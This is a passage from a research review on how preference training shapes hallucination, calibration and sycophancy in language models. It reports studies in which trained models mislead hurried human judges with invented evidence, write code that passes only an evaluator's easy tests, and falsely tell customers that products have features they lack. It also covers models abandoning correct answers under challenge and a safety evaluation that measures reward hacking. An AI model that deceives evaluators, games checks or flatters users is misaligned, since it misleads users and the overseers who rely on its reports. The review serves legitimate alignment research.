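Later work has found that much of the damage can be repaired without retraining the model. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave full confidence on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. After the researchers fitted a correction to the raw confidence scores, the average calibration error was below 5% on most benchmarks.

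Corrections of this kind usually need questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids this by using a pretrained model, which tends to be well calibrated, to correct a post-trained one. The two models can differ in size, and one experiment used a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model to correct all its post-trained Qwen2.5 models. Calibration error can be large before correction, and was 21% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU. *DiCal* (2026) also corrects post-trained models, including those trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

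Correcting the confidence scores doesn't change any answers, so it doesn't prevent false statements by itself. A product has to use the scores, for example by declining to answer when confidence is low. In a test reported in *Rational Tuning*, rejecting every question with a corrected confidence below 90% brought the error rate on the rest to roughly 10% or less, and the same relationship held approximately for other thresholds.

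### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that pretraining produces such errors and that grading keeps them in the finished model.

The pretraining argument extends an earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It starts with a yes-or-no test. Half of the statements in the test are valid ones from the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

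$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate is how often the model generates an error. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of such statements, at least 19% of the responses it generates must be wrong.

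Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, the theory predicts an error rate of at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The share matters because it is a standard estimate of how much the model has never seen.

A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would predict text very badly. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A good base model must therefore make some errors, even if every sentence in its training data is true. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a finished chatbot could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

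The grading argument explains why chatbots still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model's confidence is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

With no penalty, this is simply $p$, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, an answer held at 60% confidence has an expected score of $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$. Abstaining scores 0 and wins. The break-even point is a confidence of 75%. (The paper's text pairs that threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

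The penalty also reverses the ranking of the three invented models. Version A's score falls from 63 to −18, the starting model's from 45 to 0, and Version B's from 27 to 18. Kalai and colleagues want the standard benchmarks to include such penalties and to state the confidence threshold in each question. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would change little while most of the influential benchmarks still reward guessing.

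The pretraining argument is a theorem about base models under simplified conditions. The grading argument proves only that guessing raises scores on these benchmarks. How much of a chatbot's guessing it explains depends on how hard developers optimise for those scores, and Kalai and colleagues report no training experiment that measures this.

### When judges can't check the facts

Both arguments would hold without any human feedback. Human preferences affect training when the grader is a person or a reward model that imitates one. Raters can mark down a false answer if they know the subject, but if they can't check it, they have to go by how convincing it sounds.

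If raters choose a confident false answer over "I don't know" 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the false answer over "I don't know" by about 4,800. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states more generally that a reward favouring detail and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards elaborate fabrications. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility, and its tendency to hedge suggests that preference training can also make a model more cautious.

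In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used PPO to further train two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through SFT, so comparing the models before and after PPO isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning.

In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. One learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot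 study.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Then 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
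|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

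Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, and most individual evaluators made more mistakes. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

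The main objection is that the evaluators had too little time. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the extra training, compared with 50% for random guessing. The result therefore applies best to hurried judges who can't check much, and experts with more time might do better. However, the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the resulting model was just as misleading. In the programming experiment, the reward came from an automatic check instead of human preferences, so tests that are too easy seem to cause the same problem as easily convinced raters.

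### A shopping assistant that stopped reporting what it knew

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the model has the facts. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. An assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks about one feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's instructions list each product's features, but some entries are unspecified. The researchers recorded how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after preference training for customer satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

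| What the assistant's instructions say | Claims the feature before | Claims the feature after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Liang and colleagues also asked the models about the same features in multiple-choice form and took the probability of each answer as the model's internal belief. They measured indifference to truth as

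$$1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between that belief and what the assistant told the customer. The score rose by 0.285 after training. The models could still largely pick out the right answer when asked directly, but what they told customers depended less on it.

In the forum thread *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?*, one commenter thought RLHF encourages falsehoods because any believable answer can win approval. Another replied that a confused model isn't lying, because lying requires knowing better. By that standard, the shopping assistant is closer to lying than to confusion, while DeepSeek-V3's birthday guesses look more like confusion.

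The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbots. The models came from the group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where Llama-3.1-70B, not a person, played the customer and supplied the preferences. The shopping models were trained only on data from that setting. In a broader test with 2,400 scenarios and 100 kinds of assistant, four types of misleading language became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common. People agreed very little on what counts as misleading language, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The false claims about products are firmer evidence, because the researchers knew which features each product had.

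*RLHS* also describes a remedy, in which the simulated customer learns how the purchase turned out before rating the assistant, for instance whether the television really had the feature. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while customers made worse purchases, but training on ratings given after the outcome improved both. The researchers used the same training algorithms, PPO and DPO, each time, so the harm came from what the customer could see when rating.

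*GRATH* (2024) gives a similar reason for optimism about DPO. It trained a model on 700 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and the correct one was always preferred. The model became more truthful, but the benefit shrank as the training answers became less like those in the test. Preference training can reduce false statements when the preferred answers are reliably true, at least on similar questions.

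### Dividing the credit in deployed chatbots

The figures above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how often chatbots hallucinate in late 2026. Rates in newer system cards and independent tests are easy to misread unless the tester reports how many questions the model declined and whether it could search the web. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None of them searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. A search might have corrected the answers without any change to the models' weights.

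A chatbot may hallucinate less for reasons other than training on human preferences. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, though they note that a model can still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Larger models and more pretraining data also help. When Fortune (2023) asked how OpenAI had reduced GPT-4's hallucinations, Ilya Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." His colleague Jakub Pachocki said that the model's size and the larger amount of pretraining data seemed to be part of the reason.

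Written reasoning can remove errors that search can't. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Preference data is unlikely to explain that difference, because R1's training relied heavily on verifiable rewards. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, however. Reasoning before answering can make calibration worse, according to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

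Safety training may also make a model readier to say "I don't know". Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals of harmful requests in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each kind, they averaged the difference in the models' internal activity between questions that called for a refusal and similar questions that didn't. The two averages pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. One of their training schedules, which taught safety refusals before knowledge refusals, made the models answer fewer factual questions correctly. A fall in wrong answers after post-training could therefore be partly a side effect of learning to refuse.

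Verifiable-reward training can reduce or increase hallucination, depending on how the program scores "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the reward encourages guessing for the same reason the benchmarks do. A developer can give partial credit for "I don't know", but the reward can reinforce that answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Reflection AI therefore first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Beam to produce it.

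## Testing whether preference training makes models agree with users

Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement) is the best-supported of the harms that people blame on preference training. A theorem explains how such training can increase sycophancy. In experiments, researchers changed the preference data while keeping the starting model the same, and the rate of sycophancy changed. These experiments also show that preference training can reduce sycophancy.

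### How testers measure sycophancy

Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They tested models trained with RLHF for helpfulness only. A simulated user stated a view on politics, philosophy or language research and then asked a multiple-choice question, and the models tended to pick the answer that matched that view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues also found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this.

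*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested written answers from five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It used the first four tests in this table. The last comes from more recent work.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asks for comments on an argument, poem or solution, and says "I really like" it or "I really dislike" it | The comments become more positive or negative to match |
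| Challenge | Answers a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The model apologises or switches to a wrong answer |
| Suggested answer | Adds a hesitant wrong guess to a factual question | The model gets fewer questions right |
| Mimicry | Asks about a famous poem but names the wrong poet | The model repeats the error, though it knows the poet |
| Social | Describes something the user did | The model approves of an action that most people would condemn |

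All five assistants were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged. A wrong guess from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27% and affected GPT-4 the least.

Agreement is often the right response, so a test that counts every agreement will overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grading model first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or false.

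### Whether judges reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, all trained with human feedback, so the tests alone could not show whether the feedback made the assistants agree with users. To see which answers people prefer, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a statistical model to predict the human choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

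Bhattacharjee and colleagues again tested whether judges prefer answers that agree with the user, using three datasets, and found a weak preference. They measured how often the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing one did, then subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so judges in one setting can reward agreement that judges in another slightly penalise.

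Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared convincing answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, so reward models and crowdworkers would probably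 choose ordinary flattery less often.

A reward model that sometimes prefers agreement doesn't always produce a more sycophantic chatbot. Best-of-N sampling optimises against a reward model by drawing N answers from a fixed chatbot model and keeping the one with the highest reward. With Claude 2's reward model and up to 32 answers per prompt, this reduced sycophancy on the suggested-answer and mimicry tests. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, sycophancy rose on the feedback and mimicry tests. It was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

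### When optimisation increases agreement

These mixed results are what a theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, would lead one to expect. It starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, which reweights the starting model's answers by their rewards. Write $t$ for the strength of optimisation, which is $1/\beta$ in the earlier formulas, so a weaker drift penalty means a larger $t$. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The change in the probability of agreeing is then

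$$P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A(y),\; e^{\,t\,r(x,y)}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\,r(x,y)}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on the covariance. Training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{tr}$ than correcting ones. The same formula holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

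Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0.5. At strength 1, the weights are $e^{1} = 2.72$ for agreeing and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ for correcting, and the new probability of agreeing is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \times 1.65} \approx 0.41$$

The table repeats the calculation for stronger optimisation and for a model that agreed only 1% of the time at first.

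| Strength $t$ | Drift penalty $\beta$ | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs changes little under weak optimisation, because it produces few agreeing answers to reinforce. Strong optimisation can still make it agree more often.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that judges prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, even a 56% preference would raise agreement from 30% to 83%, so the preferences that Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. measured are not reassuring just because they are small.

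Because the weighting is exponential, average rewards can mislead, and stronger optimisation can turn a rise in agreement into a fall. Suppose corrections still have an average reward of 0.5, but nine in ten get 0 and one in ten is excellent and gets 5. Under very weak optimisation, agreement rises slightly, as the averages suggest. At strength 1, the excellent corrections have a weight of about 148 each, and agreement falls from 30% to 7%.

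Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the judges. Under weak optimisation, only judges' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap. Judges might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would apply to thumbs-up ratings from a product's users, such as those used to train OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

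To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took questions from Sharma and colleagues' challenge and suggested-answer tests. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As predicted, with best-of-N sampling, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. They also found that an open Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after PPO than before.

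The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the theorem. The researchers got the agreeing answers by telling the model to support the user. This may also have made the answers warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. Companies often use much larger reward models than those tested. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation of a given reward, so it doesn't show how far a real training run will go.

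### Olmo 3, where the teachers mattered

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiments in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each correct answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" and "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." They measured the share of correct answers that the model abandoned for a wrong one.

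The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. The rate was similar, at about 33%, after verifiable-reward training. To find out why the rate rose after DPO, Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on different preference data.

| Training after Olmo 3's SFT stage | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| The official DPO stage | 31.6% |
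| DPO, preferring Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's | 38.1% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO, only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged | 21.1% |
| SFT on the preferred answers from the official data | 21.3% |

About half of Olmo 3's preference data consists of pairs in which the large Qwen model's response is always preferred to the tiny one's. When challenged, the large model abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and the tiny one 0.6%. DPO makes the student more like the preferred teacher and less like the rejected one, so the student learned the large model's greater tendency to give way along with its higher quality.

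The student abandoned 38% of its answers, far more than its better teacher, the large Qwen model, so it was not just copying that teacher. This also explains why SFT on the preferred answers had less than half the effect of the official DPO stage, which contrasts them with the rejected answers.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo 2 families. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two teachers abandoned their answers explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In one pair, the preferred teacher abandoned 27.1% of its answers, twice Qwen3-32B's rate, but the rejected teacher abandoned 46.4%. After training, that student abandoned 11.9% of its answers, slightly less than the SFT checkpoint did. When the researchers swapped the teachers' roles, the student abandoned 17.9%.

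The result doesn't depend on DPO's particular formula. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers gave rates between 32% and 45%.

In Tülu 3, an older open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate instead fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after the official DPO stage, and to 5.3% by the end of training. For Tülu 3's preference data, a GPT judge had chosen between answers from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and SFT checkpoint but replaced the answers with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

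### Why no single example looked sycophantic

A developer who read through Olmo 3's preference data would probably not have noticed the problem. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of these conversations, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer under pressure in any of them.

The preferred answers did not agree with users more in general either. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate agreement in every pair, and the preferred answers scored slightly lower than the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' account implies that a reward learned from judgements like these should discourage sycophancy. The student still became more sycophantic, in a situation that the data hardly covered.

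The theorem still applies, because it holds for whatever reward the training produces. But its explanation of where a biased reward comes from doesn't fit this case. The bias came from thousands of small differences between the responses of two Qwen models, none of which had to be about agreement. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method had marked as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Training on a random 10,000 pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, while training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1%, which also suggests that the effect was spread across many examples.

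These results have limits. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the questions were easy, and the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't explain or defend an answer as a chatbot normally would. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated the behaviour, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the full exam from 56% after SFT to 39%. As with Olmo 3's refusals, we can learn little about human raters from these results.

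The result also depended on how the user challenged the model's answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 already agreed about 97% of the time after SFT, and DPO didn't increase that rate.

This last point may help explain why other studies locate sycophancy at different stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 through training and finds that the base models already switched from right to wrong answers at high rates. The SFT checkpoints did so less, but excessive validation of the user's feelings jumped at SFT in every family. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer under a bare challenge, but post-trained models did. A base model may repeat a user's wrong answer simply because it is in the text, while a bare "Are you sure?" contains no answer to repeat.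 If so, preference training can increase one form of sycophancy while another was already present in the base model.

### Whether the problem is structural

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into preference training. A judge's choice between two answers compresses many considerations into one. Because agreement with the user tends to go with perceived quality, Cheng argues, the model learns to agree as a shortcut. Cheng concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem and recommends training on what is wrong with an answer, because errors are easier to define and check.

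If judges favour agreement, collecting more comparisons from the same judges only teaches the model their bias more precisely. The bias remains in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of the reward, which assumes unlimited data.

But improving the data is a different remedy from adding more of it. Blank and colleagues kept the method, prompts and starting checkpoint the same and changed only which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers. Sycophancy rates ranged from under 1% to 38%. Tülu 3's official DPO stage lowered the rate. Blank and colleagues' results support the claim that preference training amplifies differences between preferred and rejected answers, including unintended ones, so its effect on sycophancy depends on the data. This is narrower than their own claim that sycophancy is a feature of the method.

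Quan Cheng also cites Claude as evidence, claiming it is less sycophantic because Anthropic trained it mainly on written prohibitions. But Sharma and colleagues, the source cited for this claim, found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. The method used to train Claude, Constitutional AI, is also a form of preference training in the broad sense.

Written instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using an AI judge that scored answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model wrote the scoring rules without being told anything about sycophancy, but its rule for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained two models for each of 20 values, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge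 that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasised value in all 20 cases, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9% for the opposite. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. With 20 values picked at random, inappropriate agreement was sometimes higher with the emphasised value and sometimes lower.

Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 makes the two rewards equal and keeps agreement at 30% however strong the optimisation is. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training,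 though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### How common it is in deployed chatbots

The best-known survey is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It measures how often 11 deployed models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

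| Material | Number of prompts | Models' endorsement rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | Not given |

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase from 39% to 58%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate on the advice requests. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had condemned the author. It is still striking that the models sided with the author in 51% of these cases.

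Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more. If a developer trained on ratings like these, the reward would favour agreement, and training could then make the model more sycophantic, as Shapira and colleagues' theorem describes.

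That is a reason to suspect preference training, but the survey measured only finished models, so it can't show what caused the agreement. The models could also have learned to agree with users from pretraining text, the example answers in SFT, or teacher models.

Differences between products are also hard to attribute to training, because information about the user in the prompt can change how often a chatbot agrees, even when its weights stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the question raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o mini.

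## Separating preference training from supervised fine-tuning

To find out which stage of training made a chatbot agree with users, refuse requests or invent facts, a developer can rebuild the model as it stood before preference training by giving the base model supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and stopping there. The developer then runs the same tests on this checkpoint and the finished model, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. Any difference beyond chance comes from something after SFT. To find the cause, the developer repeats the later training from the checkpoint with part of the data changed, as Blank and colleagues did when they changed the teacher models behind Olmo 3's preference pairs.

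### Gemini without its later training

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, compares two commercial models before and after the training that follows SFT. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

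| Test | What the model received | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment dilemmas | Single prompts adapted from Petri, an automated auditing framework | How often a grading model judged the decision wrong, and how often the model seemed aware of the test |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe response rate and over-refusal |
| Reward hacking | A programming problem to optimise, with a timing script the model could not edit | How often the model cheated |
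| Real use | 50,000 random, anonymised user prompts from Google's AI Studio | How often grading models flagged various behaviours in the reasoning or the answer |

The team also used ODCV, a benchmark in which an agent with tools faces an ethical conflict under pressure to perform. On all these tests, the SFT-only and production models behaved similarly. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised them. They did not want to extend the claim to other model families, and they noted that it might not hold for future Gemini versions.

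When two models score about the same, a larger test can rule out smaller differences between them. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 5% of 500 harmful prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, so later training could have halved the rate without the test detecting it. If a behaviour appears in 1% of each model's answers to 50,000 prompts, the interval is about plus or minus 0.12 points. But the team warns that many of the flags on the user prompts were probably false. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of answers, and later training cuts the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from about 1.2% to 1.1%.

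The effects of two later stages can also cancel out. Latif and colleagues found that in the reasoning branch of Olmo 3, DPO raised the unsafe response rate on SORRY-Bench and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 7.6%, close to the 8.9% after SFT. Someone who tested only the SFT checkpoint and the final model could have concluded that preference training had almost no effect.

One reader of the Gemini post suggested that the company's post-training team was "just bad at safety RL". If so, the result reflects Gemini's recipe and is little evidence of what stronger preference training could do. This remains possible because the post does not describe what the later stages rewarded. Another commenter thought the Petri-style tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Calibration is a plausible example, because the tests score what a model writes and not the probabilities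 it assigns.

A third commenter asked how the base models had scored. Without those scores, readers can't tell how much of the result came from pretraining and how much from SFT. Others asked whether the SFT data and settings exactly matched those of the production models, and what the team counted as SFT. The definition matters because a developer can give a model a system prompt, collect its answers, and train another model to imitate them without the prompt. This uses the same loss as ordinary SFT, but the answers may reflect a lot of earlier training.

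### Preference training that undid SFT

In a much smaller model, later training removed a large part of what SFT had taught. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 into six branches, each of which finished pretraining on a different set of 500 million tokens. One set was ordinary web text, and another consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

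After SFT, the branches scored within about one point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then measured how much refusal each branch lost during DPO:

$$E = R_{\mathrm{SFT}} - R_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Averaged over three sets of prompts, $R$ fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. The gap was widest on XSTest's unsafe prompts, where $R$ fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. The other four branches did about as badly as the web-text branch, or only slightly better. When the researchers replaced DPO with verifiable-reward training on a simple arithmetic task, $R$ again fell far more in the web-text branch than in the safety-text branch.

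Preference training on general data can therefore undo much of the refusal that SFT taught, at least in a model this small. How much it undoes can depend on differences that no test detected after SFT, so the developer has to run the before-and-after comparison on the product's actual SFT checkpoint. Another checkpoint with the same scores might respond differently to the same preference data. The protection from safety text shrank to almost nothing when that text made up a much smaller share of pretraining, so the 8-point gap is a poor guide to models trained on trillions of tokens.

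Another way to separate the two kinds of training is to give them the same goal. A later Google DeepMind post describes trying this while teaching Gemini 3 Flash a list of positive traits. For SFT, a model wrote conversations in which the assistant showed the traits. For preference training, the team paired similar answers with rejected ones from a model that wasn't told to show the traits. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely improbable without making the preferred ones more likely, so the team switched to a bounded variant. The variant sometimes did marginally better than SFT, but not consistently, and it was harder to keep stable, so the team decided it wasn't worth using. When a capable model can already demonstrate a trait, preference pairs may add little to imitation. The experiment doesn't show how the model that wrote the demonstrations acquired the trait.

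### Preference effects passed on through SFT

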